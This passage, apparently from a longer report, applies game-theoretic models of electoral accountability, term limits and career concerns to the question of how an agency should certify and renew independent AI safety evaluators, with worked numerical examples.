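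High results then indicate high ability, provided that each higher result is stronger evidence of effort than the one below it. The better an agent's first-term result, the more the principal expects from its second term. The cut-off is the result at which this expectation equals the value of starting again with a newcomer. The cut-off rule and the agents' behaviour are each a sensible response to the other.

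An agent right at the cut-off must be expected to do at least as well in its second term as a newcomer would in its first. This is because the newcomer can be renewed if it does well, whereas the agent at the cut-off has only one term left.

### The two-term example

In the running example, unlike in this model, skill raises an evaluator's chance of finding a defect and does not make effort easier. The only results are a find and a miss, so the obvious cut-off is a find. The values are still 10 for a certificate, 0.6 for effort and 0.9 for the discount factor. Half of all applicants are competent, and nobody can serve more than two terms.

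A competent evaluator coasts in its second term and finds the defect with probability 0.8. If competent newcomers work, a find raises the probability that an evaluator is competent from 0.5 to 0.75. The certifier then compares:

- renewing it: 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.675
- hiring a newcomer: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60

After the evaluator finds a defect, the certifier prefers to renew it, even knowing that it will then make less effort. After a miss, the probability that the evaluator is competent is only 0.125, and if renewed it would find the next defect with a probability of about 0.36, so the certifier prefers a newcomer. Because the certifier already prefers to renew after a find and replace after a miss, it doesn't need to promise to follow that rule.

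A patient certifier would also count the chance that the newcomer earns a second term. Since 60% of newcomers succeed, each newcomer serves 1.6 terms on average and finds an average of 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.675 = 1.005 defects. That is about 0.63 per term, still less than the 0.675 expected from an evaluator in its second term.

Competent newcomers make the effort because they expect to gain more than the 0.6 it costs them. Effort raises their chance of renewal from 0.8 to 0.9, and a second term, discounted to today, is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 to them, so the expected gain is 0.1 × 9 = 0.9.

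The success rate of renewed evaluators falls from 100% in their first term to 67.5% in their second. Most of this fall occurs because the certifier renewed evaluators that had found their first defect, and some of them had been lucky. Even if the competent ones had kept working, the group would have found only 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3, or 75%, of defects in the second term. Coasting accounts for the remaining 7.5 percentage points.

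The incentive to work is fairly fragile. Working would be worthwhile only if the certifier learned the truth about at least two thirds of cases (0.6/0.9) before the renewal decision. If it learned the truth about only 2%, and each evaluator examined one system per term, the gain from working would be 0.018, far below the cost of 0.6.

### Why equally able evaluators stop working

Now suppose that everyone knows all evaluators to be competent, but the two-term limit remains. A renewed evaluator would coast and find 80% of defects. If newcomers worked, they would find 90%, so the certifier would replace every evaluator after one term, whatever its result. Newcomers would expect this and coast too, so nobody would work in either term, even though a second term would be worth far more than the effort.

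This is the unravelling result in Banks and Sundaram's model, and Squintani's sketch of the proof follows the same steps. If agents of a single type put extra effort into their first term, the principal would want to dismiss them all afterwards, so the extra effort would gain them nothing. If the principal instead renewed only those with good results, agents would put in extra effort, and the principal would again want to dismiss them all. As a result, agents put in only the effort they would choose for its own sake in both terms.

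In Ferejohn's model, voters could use renewal to motivate identical politicians because an incumbent and a newcomer would behave the same way. With a term limit, an incumbent entering the final term has no renewal to work for, so a newcomer is the better choice. Lengthening the limit does not help. If evaluators were equally able and limited to ten terms, the certifier would refuse to grant a tenth, because the evaluator would coast in it. The ninth would then be the last term, so the certifier would refuse that too, and by the same reasoning it would never renew an evaluator after the first.

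Under a term limit, the prospect of renewal therefore disciplines evaluators only if the certifier is uncertain enough about their competence. In the running example, let p be the share of applicants that are competent. If competent newcomers work, the probability that one is competent after a find is 0.9p / (0.3 + 0.6p). A renewed evaluator would then find the next defect with probability 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9p / (0.3 + 0.6p), and a newcomer with probability 0.3 + 0.6p. Renewal is worthwhile only if p is 0.75 or less. When p is higher, the certifier learns little from a find, and the loss from a renewed evaluator's coasting outweighs the gain from screening.

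| Competent applicants | Competent newcomers that work | Defects that newcomers find |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | all | 60% |
| 75% | all | 75% |
| 90% | 34% | 78% |
| 100% | none | 80% |

A tougher entrance examination may therefore give the certifier evaluators that are more competent but less diligent. The certifier still gains overall in this example, because a competent evaluator that makes little effort is much better than an incompetent one.

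According to Banks and Sundaram's abstract, agents of any given type are more productive when the pool also contains other types, yet adding uncertainty about types "cannot benefit the principal except in uninteresting cases". Both can hold because the uncertainty that produces the extra effort also means having worse agents in the pool. In the table, a certifier facing an even mix of competent and incompetent evaluators gets more work from the competent ones than a certifier facing only competent ones does, but its newcomers find 60% of defects rather than 80%. According to Squintani, adding worse types cannot make the principal better off, and adding better types cannot make it worse off. Adding better types is presumably one of the uninteresting cases.

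Squintani also describes a comparison in which uncertainty about agents' types leads to better results. The alternative to the mixed pool is a group of identical agents who, left to themselves, would produce the average of what the different types would produce. In the running example, these identical evaluators would find 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 55%, of defects and would have no reason to work harder. The mixed pool finds about 63%, because the certifier can keep the better evaluators and competent newcomers work to be kept.

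### When coasting does more damage

The example worked because coasting was only slightly harmful. If a competent evaluator found only 60% of defects when coasting, instead of 80%, effort would matter more, and the certifier would have more trouble getting it.

If all competent newcomers work, finding a defect still raises the probability that an evaluator is competent to 0.75. But a renewed evaluator has only a 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.525 chance of finding the next defect, compared with 0.60 for a newcomer. The certifier will therefore not renew anyone, so working cannot be worthwhile for competent newcomers.

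Universal coasting is not an equilibrium either. If every evaluator coasted, a newcomer would find the defect with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. An evaluator who found it would be competent with probability 2/3 and, if renewed, would succeed with probability 0.50. The certifier would therefore want to renew successful evaluators, and competent newcomers would start working to earn renewal.

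The equilibrium is mixed, so some competent newcomers work and the certifier renews some of those that succeed. Each side must be indifferent between its two options, since otherwise it would always choose the better one.

The certifier's indifference determines how often competent newcomers work. Let q be the probability that a competent newcomer finds the defect, which is 0.6 if none work and 0.9 if all do. A newcomer of unknown skill succeeds with probability 0.5q + 0.15. After a find, the probability that it is competent is q / (q + 0.3), so once renewed it succeeds with probability 0.3 + 0.3q / (q + 0.3). Setting the two success rates equal gives

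0.5q + 0.15 = 0.3 + 0.3q / (q + 0.3)

which simplifies to q² − 0.6q − 0.09 = 0. The positive solution is q ≈ 0.724. Since q rises by 0.3 when everyone goes from coasting to working, the share that work is (0.724 − 0.6) / 0.3, or about 41%.

The certifier renews a successful evaluator with the probability x that leaves evaluators indifferent between working and not working. Working raises the chance of a find by 0.3, so the gain from working is 0.3 × x × 9 = 2.7x. This equals the cost of working, 0.6, when x = 2/9.

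These proportions could arise without anyone choosing at random. The 41% could be the share of competent firms that happen to be diligent, and an agency whose budget and staff vary could end up renewing two in nine successful evaluators without adopting that as a policy. Renewal would look arbitrary to the firms, since seven in nine evaluators that had found the defect would lose their certificates. Only about 11% of all newcomers would reach a second term. The certifier would learn of about 51% of defects, compared with 60% if all competent newcomers worked.

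Making the certificate more valuable does not raise effort here. If it were worth 20 per term instead of 10, evaluators would be indifferent at a renewal probability of 1/9, but the share that work would stay at 41% because it depends only on the certifier's comparison. *Term limits and bounds on policy responsiveness in dynamic elections* (Duggan, 2017) proves a related result for elections with a two-term limit. As politicians value office more and more, the ablest type mixes between shirking and extremely high effort, but average effort remains bounded because voters cannot commit in advance.

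The difficulty arises partly because the newcomer has a second term to work for. Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg (2017), in *Accountability and Information in Elections*, use a two-period model in which whoever wins the election is in a last term and makes the least possible effort. Voters therefore compare candidates only on ability. Similarly, if certification were due to end after the next term, a newcomer would make minimal effort and find only 45% of defects. The certifier would then renew a successful evaluator, who would be expected to find 52.5%, and competent evaluators would work in the first term to earn renewal. Two-period models can thus make the promise of renewal look more credible than it would be in a scheme that continues.

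### Selecting good evaluators or punishing bad work

In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, a 1999 chapter, Fearon contrasts elections as a way to sanction poor performance, as in Barro's and Ferejohn's models, with elections as a way to select good politicians. He argues that selection is often the better description, because voters who look ahead will choose whichever candidate they expect to do better, even if that is an incumbent who deserves punishment. He finds this account more plausible when voters can barely observe or interpret what politicians do, but candidates differ and voters can tell them apart to some extent.

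Certifiers are probably in this position too. An agency may have little idea how many hours an evaluator spent on a test but still have a reasonable idea of whether the evaluator's staff are competent.

An evaluator may work hard even if the certifier never punishes anyone. In the Banks and Sundaram equilibrium, the principal bases each decision only on who is likely to do better next term. The agents work because their effort affects that judgment. An observer would see evaluators with bad results lose their certificates and might well mistake this for punishment.

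Effort can also make selection easier or harder. Ashworth and colleagues show that this depends on whether effort and ability are complements, so that more effort widens the gap between able and less able politicians, or substitutes, so that it narrows the gap. In their model, politicians don't know their own ability, so they don't work hard to signal it. Their effort only changes how much voters can learn about ability from the outcome. If effort and ability are substitutes, stronger incentives make the outcome less informative, and voters can end up worse off despite the extra effort.

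The running example assumes that competence and effort are complements, since effort helps only competent evaluators. Suppose instead that the certifier judged evaluators on a long checklist that anyone could complete with enough hours. Effort might raise an incompetent evaluator's success rate from 0.3 to 0.7 and a competent one's from 0.8 to 0.9. If everyone worked, a find would raise the probability of competence only from 0.50 to 0.56. A renewed evaluator, now coasting, would find 58% of defects, against 80% for a working newcomer, so the certifier would not renew it. Newcomers would work only if they could expect renewal, which the certifier would not want to grant. Open-ended tests give the certifier a better chance of screening and motivating together, because an expert with more time finds more, while a novice mostly repeats the same attempts.

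The effect of screening also depends on the trait the certifier screens for. Some evaluators may be conscientious by temperament and keep working when nothing is at stake, and selecting them would reduce the problem of the final term. However, opportunists have an incentive to imitate them. Suppose that all evaluators are competent, half are conscientious, and coasting lowers the share of defects an evaluator finds from 90% to 60%. If the opportunists always worked in their first term, the two groups' records would be indistinguishable. A renewed evaluator would then find 75% of defects on average and a newcomer 90%, so the certifier would renew nobody and the opportunists would gain nothing by working. In equilibrium, they work only about 16% of the time in their first term. If they worked more often, a good record would be too weak a sign of conscientiousness to justify renewal.

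### Fixed terms, rotation and final terms

In the original example, a competent evaluator that coasts finds 80% of defects. If certificates could not be renewed, evaluators would have no reason to work and the certifier would have no chance to screen them. Evaluators would then find 55% of defects on average, the same as if certificates lasted for ever. Allowing one renewal raises the average to about 63%. In the harder example, where a competent evaluator that coasts finds only 60%, one renewal raises the average from 45% to about 51%.

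A two-term limit still produces many final terms. In the original example, second terms make up 37.5% of all terms served, and competent evaluators coast in all of them. In their survey *The Political Economy of Dynamic Elections*, Duggan and Martinelli (2017) conclude that repeated elections can make politicians responsive to voters under general conditions, but that term limits weaken this result.

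Mandatory rotation, a rule that a developer must change its evaluator every few years, need not have the same effect. An evaluator that has to leave one developer can go on to another, and if its certificate depends on its work for all of them, it still has something to lose in its last year with each. A rule that forced it out of the market altogether would create a true final term. So would certifying an evaluator separately for each developer, with a fixed limit on each certificate. (Financial auditing provides evidence on how rotation works in practice, which a later section discusses.)

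Even without a formal limit, some evaluators will be in a final term that the certifier does not know about. A small firm may be planning to sell itself, or a non-profit may be about to run out of money. In the original example, a competent newcomer would coast if it saw a less than two-thirds chance of being able to use a second certificate. Barro suggested that political parties ease the same problem with politicians in their final term, because parties outlast individual politicians and can reward former officeholders with appointments. Similarly, an evaluation firm can withhold promotion or a share of profits from staff who do careless work before they leave. This is a reason to certify organisations rather than individuals, though it helps only if the organisation expects to stay in business.

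Barro's other remedy was a pension that depends on adequate performance in the final term. A certifier could similarly hold a deposit from each evaluator and return it one term later only if the evaluator had found the defect. In the original example, effort raises the chance of getting the deposit back by 0.1, so the deposit must be at least 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.9), or about 6.7, which is two thirds of a certificate's value for one term. If coasting lowered the success rate to 0.6, a deposit of about 2.2 would be enough. Unlike renewal, a deposit works even if all evaluators are equally able, because its return doesn't depend on how the certifier expects them to perform next. But the certifier has to learn whether the evaluator found the defect. If it learned this in only 2% of cases and returned the deposit in all the others, the deposit would have to be about 333, more than most small evaluators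 could afford.

The wish for renewal can also make behaviour worse. Smart and Sturm (2013) argue that term limits can serve voters because even public-spirited politicians may avoid the right decision if it would hurt their chances of re-election. Kartik and Van Weelden (2018), in *Reputation Effects and Incumbency (Dis)Advantage*, consider the choice between an incumbent and a newcomer who is under more pressure to build a reputation. This pressure gives newcomers an advantage if it improves behaviour and incumbents an advantage if it distorts behaviour.

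AI evaluators could feel both kinds of pressure. The hope of renewal might lead an evaluator to run tedious but necessary tests. It might also lead it to exaggerate a doubtful danger, because it could lose its certificate over a missed defect, while a false alarm would probably never come to light. An evaluator in its final term has less reason to do either. A certifier that could assign the work might therefore give laborious testing to evaluators that still hope for renewal, and some of the hardest judgement calls to experienced ones that no longer need it.

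## Renewal rules over a long career, and what commitment adds

Under a two-term limit, an evaluator has only one future certificate to lose. Without a limit, an evaluator that works hard can expect to keep its certificate for many terms, so the threat of losing it is much stronger. In the running example with a two-term limit, competent newcomers worked hard only if the certifier learned the truth about at least two thirds of cases before deciding on renewal.

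Now return to the case of unlimited terms and equally competent evaluators, in which the certifier dismisses any evaluator it knows to have missed a defect. If it learns the truth about only a share s of cases, then for an evaluator that always works, a certificate is worth

V = 9.4 / (0.1 + 0.09s)

Coasting for a term saves 0.6 but reduces expected future value by 0.09 × s × V, where s is the share of cases in which the certifier learns the truth. Working is therefore worthwhile if s is at least 0.076, so dropping the term limit cuts the necessary share from 67% to about 8%. A certifier that relied on accidents and learned the truth about only 2% of cases would still be below that threshold. Planting defects in a tenth of cases would be enough, provided that evaluators could not tell planted defects from real ones.

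### What commitment is worth

The threat of dismissal is credible here only because all the evaluators are equally able. If half of all applicants are incompetent, the certifier may prefer to make an exception for an evaluator that has proved its competence.

Suppose the certifier knows that an evaluator is competent, learns the truth about every case and, like evaluators, discounts future terms at 0.9. The table shows the average share of defects found from now on, with earlier terms weighted more.

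| Rule for a proven evaluator | Defects found |
|---|---|
| Never dismiss it | 80% |
| Dismiss it after any miss | 84% |
| After each miss, dismiss it with probability 1/13 | 89% |

If the certifier never dismisses the evaluator, the evaluator coasts. Dismissing it after any miss stops the coasting, but the certifier then often has to replace a good evaluator with an unknown one. The lottery does best because a secure certificate is worth about 88 to the evaluator, so even a small risk of losing it makes coasting unprofitable.

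Both threats require commitment. Under the stricter rule, a certifier that dismisses a proven evaluator can expect an average of only 78% of defects to be found from then on, while it searches for another good evaluator. It would do better to keep the proven evaluator even if that evaluator never tried hard again, so the threat works only if something binds the certifier, such as a regulation it cannot easily waive. The certifier most needs this commitment for the evaluators it least wants to lose. Commitment raises the share of defects found here from 80% to as much as 89%.

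### Security that grows with the record

The lottery treats a proven evaluator the same way forever. Acharya, Lipnowski and Ramos (2022), in *Political Accountability Under Moral Hazard*, work out the best rule for voters who can consider a politician's whole record. As in Ferejohn's model, politicians are equally able and only they can see how favourable conditions are. Here conditions are good with a fixed probability and otherwise bad. In good conditions the result equals the politician's effort, and in bad conditions the politician fails regardless of effort.

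Suppose one term in office with no effort is worth 1 to the politician, full effort reduces that value by c, and the discount factor is δ. Under a simple cut-off rule, voters dismiss a politician after any failure and renew after any success. A renewed politician is in the same position as a newcomer. If the politician is indifferent between working and idling, that position is worth 1, because an idle politician gets one term and then loses office. The discounted reward for success is therefore δ, and the politician will make full effort only if c is at most δ. Otherwise effort is limited to a fraction δ/c of the maximum.

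To get more effort, voters have to promise successful politicians something better than a newcomer's position, which they can do by promising to forgive some future failures. But a politician who expects some forgiveness has less to lose by idling in the next term, so voters have to promise even more after another success. A politician's job security therefore grows after successes and shrinks after failures.

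In one example, Acharya and colleagues assume that conditions are good 80% of the time, c is 0.9 and δ is 0.85. Their formulas then give the following chances of surviving a failure.

| Successes in a row since taking office | Chance of keeping office after a failure |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 7% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 5 | 49% |
| 7 | 83% |
| 8 to 17 | 100%, but with less security afterwards |
| 18 | no further risk of dismissal |

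After 18 successes in a row, the politician has a job for life and stops working. Politicians who fail along the way can get there too, and eventually one of them will. The voters accept this because the prospect of a secure job motivates politicians in all the earlier terms, while the loss of effort comes late and only with politicians who have done well. Effort is highest among newcomers and tends to fall with tenure, though a politician who loses security after a failure may work harder again.

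The possible improvement over the simple rule is limited. In this illustration, the simple rule achieves δ/c, or 94%, of the best possible result for voters, and it achieves at least a share δ of that result for any values in the model. A certifier could therefore gain the most from a rule with a long memory when evaluators care little about the next renewal, for example because certificates last five years. If renewals come every year and evaluators plan to stay in business, dismissal after a bad term may do almost as well and would be much easier to explain to them.

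In the model, a success proves that the politician worked, but a competent AI evaluator that coasts still finds eight out of ten defects, so a certifier would need a longer record than the table suggests before granting much security. It could start newcomers on short certificates with a demanding standard, and offer longer certificates to evaluators with good records.

Real political careers look somewhat like those in the model. Among US House members who sought re-election between 1946 and 1984, first-term members were the most likely to lose, and data from Norway and Britain show a similar pattern. Acharya and colleagues note that other causes, such as seniority and experience, could explain this. They also argue that entrenched politicians do not by themselves show that voters have failed to hold anyone to account. Similarly, a list of certified evaluators that hardly changes from year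 to year could result from either a well-designed rule or a certifier that never dismisses anyone.

### When the principal cannot keep its promises, or does not know who is good

Voters who promise a politician a job for life would like to break that promise once they have benefited from the politician's early work. In the model, they keep it because they expect that no later politician would make any effort if they broke it. Acharya and colleagues consider this a strong assumption, so they also study voters who abandon any arrangement that leaves them too badly off. The optimal rule then keeps the same shape but caps job security, so no politician ever becomes completely safe. A politician at the cap still makes some effort, stays at the cap after a success and loses security after a failure.

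A fixed term limit of any length is a worse way to prevent entrenchment, because it removes the reward that motivates effort. For some values, including those in the illustration, a rule that uses earlier terms and has a cap can leave voters better off after every history than any rule based only on the latest term. A certifier with weak commitment can therefore still use the whole record, but it should not issue permanent certificates.

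Acharya and colleagues then add hidden ability by assuming that politicians with low skill always fail. A single success therefore proves that a politician is skilled, and the best rule dismisses anyone who fails in the first term. Voters who dismiss a skilled politician may have to go through several newcomers to find another. If a tenth of candidates are skilled and conditions are good 80% of the time, the search takes 12.5 terms on average. This difficulty makes voters more lenient towards skilled politicians, who therefore become secure and stop working earlier.

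This conflict would be most serious for a certifier in a specialised field such as testing for dangerous biology, where competent evaluators may be hardest to replace. Training more evaluators would strengthen discipline even if the new ones were no better than the old, because the certifier would have less to lose by dismissing one that did poor work. But incompetent AI evaluators sometimes find defects, so one success would not prove an evaluator competent, as it does in the model.

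In another extension, politicians sometimes receive attractive job offers from outside politics. The prospect of leaving makes them care less about future terms, but it can also help voters. The outside employer provides the reward, and when a secure, idle politician leaves, a newcomer who works can take the seat. An AI evaluator that moved into ordinary consulting after a good run would have a similar effect. Acharya and colleagues assume that the offers do not depend on how the politician behaves in office, so the result has little bearing on an evaluator whose staff hope to be hired by the developer they are testing.

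### Coming close to the ideal without commitment

Anesi and Buisseret (2022) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *Making Elections Work*. Voters in their model do not know politicians' characteristics, cannot see their actions, cannot commit in advance, and can only keep or replace the incumbent. Under certain conditions, they can still come arbitrarily close to the ideal outcome they would get if they could observe everything and commit to contracts with monetary rewards and punishments (University of Luxembourg, *Making Elections Work with Prof. Vincent Anesi*, 2021).

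The proof replaces money with time in office. Anesi and Buisseret start from a contract in which candidates report their own types and receive bonuses or fines that depend on results. They then divide time into long blocks of terms. After each block, a candidate who would have earned a bonus gets slightly more time in office in the next, and one who would have owed a fine gets slightly less. A candidate whose balance is too far from what honest work should produce is barred for a set number of blocks and can then return. Luck averages out over a long block, so candidates who work and report honestly are very unlikely to be barred.

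This argument needs three conditions, which fit AI evaluation to different degrees.

*Patience.* The result holds in the limit, as blocks grow longer and the discount factor then approaches 1. Blocks have to be long because a small amount of shirking is hard to distinguish from bad luck. In the running example, the certifier would need about 130 cases to tell a competent evaluator that works from one that coasts, with a 5% risk of error in each direction. An evaluator that tested 30 major models a year would take over four years to complete one such block, even if the certifier learned the truth about every case. If it learned the truth about only 2%, a block would last more than two centuries, and few evaluators would change their behaviour this year because of a block that ends so far in the future.

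Results must be informative enough that bonuses and fines tied to them could achieve the ideal. If they reveal too little about effort and ability for such a contract to work, longer records and more elections will not solve the problem. For AI evaluators, this condition could hold for planted defects and fail for judgements that nobody can check, such as whether a model would sabotage its users. The proof also relies on stable averages. A candidate's type may vary from term to term, but the voter has to know what a long run of honest work would look like. A certifier may not know this in a field where tests can go out of date within months.

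The proof assumes a fixed, finite pool of candidates, each with a finite number of types and possible actions, who can be barred and later readmitted. AI evaluation does have a small pool, of a few dozen organisations, but a suspension of several years could easily destroy a small non-profit, because its staff would find other work. In practice the certifier would have to choose between brief suspension and permanent removal, and would have to recruit newcomers with no track record.

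According to the University of Luxembourg's account, accountability fails because of how people use elections, not because of limits intrinsic to elections. That may be true when voters are patient and results are informative. But an AI certifier could follow the best possible rule and still fail because it learns the truth too rarely, so it would probably gain more from planting another hundred defects than from a cleverer renewal formula.

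### When more effort hides skill

Even a principal with plenty of results may learn little from them if effort makes able and less able politicians perform more alike. An example from Ashworth and colleagues shows how this loss of information can outweigh the benefit of extra effort.

| | Less able politician | More able politician | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effort | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| Medium effort | 35 | 37 | 2 |
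| High effort | 38 | 39 | 1 |

Luck adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, and 60% of politicians are the more able type. The game has two terms, so whoever holds office in the second makes no effort, and ability then matters a great deal.

Suppose a higher reward for re-election moves incumbents from medium to high effort. The average first-term result rises from 36.2 to 38.6. But the two kinds of politician are harder to tell apart, and the chance of having a more able one in the second term falls from 76% to 69%. The average second-term result drops from 27.5 to 24.9. The total for both terms falls from 63.7 to 63.5, so voters are slightly worse off.

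The loss is small even in an example built to produce one. Ashworth and colleagues also show that high effort is better for voters when nearly all politicians are of the same kind, because voters then gain little from selection. But the example can still help a certifier design tests. If evaluators have months to prepare for a planted case, an average team might catch up with an excellent one by trying everything. A tight deadline would leave a wider gap between them, at least if both had enough time to get started. The certifier could use short tests to judge skill and hidden defects in ordinary work to encourage effort.

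The same renewal rules can also lead to different levels of effort. Voters set their standard according to how hard they think the incumbent worked, and the incumbent decides how hard to work according to that standard. Ashworth and colleagues show that more than one combination of standard and effort can sustain itself, so two certifiers with identical rules could end up with evaluators that behave quite differently.

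### Going for broke

A very valuable certificate can weaken screening by making weak evaluators imitate strong ones. Duggan and Martinelli (2019), in *Electoral Accountability and Responsive Democracy*, study a two-term election in which politicians know how much effort they would make without reward. As office becomes more valuable, voters set a higher cut-off for re-election. A weak politician may then do equally well by "taking it easy" (giving up on re-election and making little effort) or "going for broke" (working almost as hard as a strong politician).

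In the numerical example, a weak politician with no re-election incentive would choose an effort of 1 and a strong one an effort of 2. With a large reward for re-election, the cut-off is about 4.2. The strong politician then chooses an effort of about 5 and wins re-election 78% of the time. The weak politician chooses a low effort 21% of the time, with almost no chance of re-election. The other 79% of the time, the weak politician chooses an effort of about 4.5 and wins in 62% of those cases.

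As the value of office grows without limit, both kinds of politician work extremely hard and their probability of re-election approaches 1. Elections then still motivate effort but no longer select between the two kinds. This can be good for voters in the first term if more effort is always better. But if politicians can do too much, as with an economic stimulus, all of them may overshoot.

In the running example, an incompetent evaluator cannot imitate a competent one because effort does not help it. A real firm with weak staff might be able to hire excellent contractors for the year before its renewal and let them go afterwards. It would have a strong reason to do this if few firms were certified and developers needed a certified evaluator to release a model. The certifier should therefore ask who did the work behind a good record and whether those people are staying.

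### Gambling for renewal

In *Electoral Gambles* (Cugnon de Sévricourt, 2025), politicians choose how hard they work and how risky their policies are. A politician whose average result is above the re-election cut-off wants as little risk as possible, but a weak one who cannot work hard enough to raise their average to the cut-off may gain from more risk, because they can only be re-elected if they get an unusually good result.

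Everyone in the model dislikes risk, and without an election to win they would all choose the safest policy. In the equilibria that Cugnon de Sévricourt studies, strong politicians always choose it. Weak ones may gamble if office is valuable enough and the gap between weak and strong is neither very small nor very large. Extra risk makes a weak politician easier to recognise when the gap is small, and even a risky policy has little chance of success when it is large. The gambling harms voters by exposing them to risk and by getting weak politicians re-elected more often.

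Voters' best response to such gambling is to re-elect incumbents only when their results are neither too bad nor too good. Strong politicians produce steady results, so an extreme success is more likely to have come from a weak politician who took a risk.

An AI evaluator can gamble by spending its whole budget pursuing one striking finding instead of covering the routine risks. Suppose an evaluator's record consists of ten cases, each with one defect, and the certifier requires seven finds. A competent evaluator that makes an effort meets this standard 99% of the time. An incompetent one, which finds each defect with probability 0.3, meets it about 1% of the time. Suppose the certifier would also renew an evaluator for a finding that made headlines, and an incompetent team could drop the ten cases to pursue a spectacular jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) with a 10% chance of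 success. Gambling would raise the team's chance of renewal from about 1% to 10%, but reduce the expected number of defects it found from 3 to 0.1.

The certifier should count striking findings separately and still require the evaluator to cover the routine cases. Striking findings can be very valuable, so the certifier shouldn't discourage evaluators from looking for them. But they are tempting to reward because an evaluator can often prove them by demonstration, whereas nobody sees the routine tests it skipped. Planting defects across many kinds of risk would expose an evaluator that had put all its effort into one.

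Cugnon de Sévricourt also finds that term limits can help voters when weak politicians gamble, because a politician who cannot be re-elected has no reason to take the risk. But term limits also remove the incentive to work hard, so they are worthwhile only if voters dislike risk enough, and they make voters worse off when nobody gambles.

### When to prefer a newcomer

The pressure on newcomers to build a reputation can count for or against them, and it has strong effects in a model by Kartik and Van Weelden. A politician sees how much an action would help voters, and good politicians take it more readily than bad ones. Voters see the action but not the circumstances, so taking it improves a politician's reputation. If re-election is valuable enough, first-term politicians take the action almost regardless of whether it is justified, while those in their last term follow their own judgement.

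If the action is generally beneficial, such as refusing a bribe, voters prefer any newcomer even to an established politician they know to be good. If it is often harmful, they prefer even an established politician they know to be bad over a newcomer. Normally the preference for newcomers could not last, because newcomers who never expected re-election would not try to impress voters. It lasts here because voters' choices are partly random, so a better reputation always improves a politician's chance of re-election. Kartik and Van Weelden find similar effects without term limits if voters know an incumbent's type after two terms, which leaves the incumbent no reputation to build.

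For an AI evaluator, the action could be warning that a system is dangerous. Suppose newcomers warn about every system because they want to seem vigilant. Established evaluators use their own judgement, and some are careful while others are lenient. Of the systems a careful evaluator would pass, 1% are dangerous, compared with 5% for a lenient one. Which evaluators the certifier should prefer depends on how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm.

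| Cost of a missed danger, relative to a false alarm | Best choice | Worst choice |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 19 times | Careful established evaluator | Newcomer |
| 19 to 99 times | Careful established evaluator | Lenient established evaluator |
| More than 99 times | Newcomer | Lenient established evaluator |

The comparison assumes that developers take every warning equally seriously. If newcomers warned about everything, developers and governments would soon ignore them, and newcomers would lose their advantage even where missed dangers were extremely harmful. Planting some sound systems among the defective ones would let the certifier catch false alarms and make warning about everything a poor way for newcomers to earn renewal.

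## When market reputation replaces the certifier, and how it fades or misfires

Suppose there is no certifier, and clients hire evaluators based on reputation, paying more for a better one. Nobody has to design a renewal rule or commit to it. An evaluator that does badly loses income because clients expect less from it next time. This section assumes that clients want accurate verdicts. The next section covers developers that pay for their own evaluations and may want something else.

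### Paying for expected talent

Bengt Holmström set out the standard model of such a market in a 1982 paper, republished in 1999. He wrote about managers, whose worry about future pay economists now call career concerns. A manager's output each term is

output = talent + effort + noise

The market sees only the manager's output, and neither the market nor the manager knows how talented the manager is. This differs from hidden competence, where evaluators know how good they are. At the start of each term the market pays a wage equal to the output it expects, so a good result brings no reward until later terms.

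After each term the market subtracts the effort it thinks the manager made and treats the rest as evidence of talent:

new estimate = (1 − k) × old estimate + k × (output − expected effort)

The weight k is h_ε / (h_t + h_ε), where h_t is the precision (one divided by the variance) of the market's current estimate and h_ε is the precision of a single result. If the two precisions start equal and talent never changes, k is 1/2 in the first term, 1/3 in the second and 1/4 in the third.

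An extra unit of effort raises the next wage by k. It also raises later wages, by less each time, because new results dilute the old one. The manager works up to the point where

marginal cost of effort in term t = β × h_ε/h_(t+1) + β² × h_ε/h_(t+2) + …

where β is the discount factor. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected Holmström's version of this formula, which also counted the current wage, although the market has already paid it.

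With equal precisions and a discount factor of 0.9, the right-hand side is 1.56 in the first term. Its efficient level is 1, since a unit of effort produces one unit of output, so a new manager works too hard. By the tenth term it has fallen to 0.53, and the manager works too little.

The market expects new managers to work hard and allows for this when judging their talent, so it is never fooled. But a new manager who eased off would look less talented than they are, so they have to keep working hard. Wolitzky (2024) points out in the lecture *Reputation in Markets* that effort doesn't depend on luck in this model. Managers who start badly work as hard as those who start well, because the market is equally unsure of both groups' talent.

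### When talent keeps changing

Holmström also considered talent that drifts at random. The market can then never be sure of it, and k settles at a positive level instead of shrinking towards zero. The table compares fixed talent with talent that changes randomly each term, with a variance one-tenth that of the noise.

| Term | Weight on latest result, fixed talent | Weight, changing talent | Return to effort, fixed talent | Return, changing talent |
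|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.56 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 1.23 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 1.04 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.71 |

If talent changes over time, the incentive is weaker at first than it would be with fixed talent, because today's result is less useful for predicting the distant future. From about the sixth term the incentive is stronger, and the return to effort levels off at βk / (1 − β(1 − k)), or 0.71.

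AI evaluators are probably closer to the second case. Their skills become outdated as AI changes, so their reputation is a less reliable guide to how skilled they are now. But this also gives clients a reason to keep checking evaluators' latest work, which gives evaluators a stronger reason to keep doing it well.

The benefit is smaller when results are noisy. If the noise had fifty times the variance, roughly what clients face when they learn the truth about 2% of cases, the long-run return would fall from 0.71 to 0.28.

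### Standing apart from the incompetent

In Holmström's model, a talented manager who makes no effort is still worth more than an untalented one. *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2001) removes that advantage. Its firms know whether they are competent or inept. A competent firm can choose high or low effort, while an inept one always makes low effort, and a competent firm that makes low effort produces nothing better than an inept one. Customers pay according to the quality they expect. A firm works to show that it is not inept. *Your Reputation Is Who You're Not, Not Who You'd Like To Be* (Mailath and Samuelson, 1998) contrasts this motive with the more usual assumption that firms try to pass for an ideal type.

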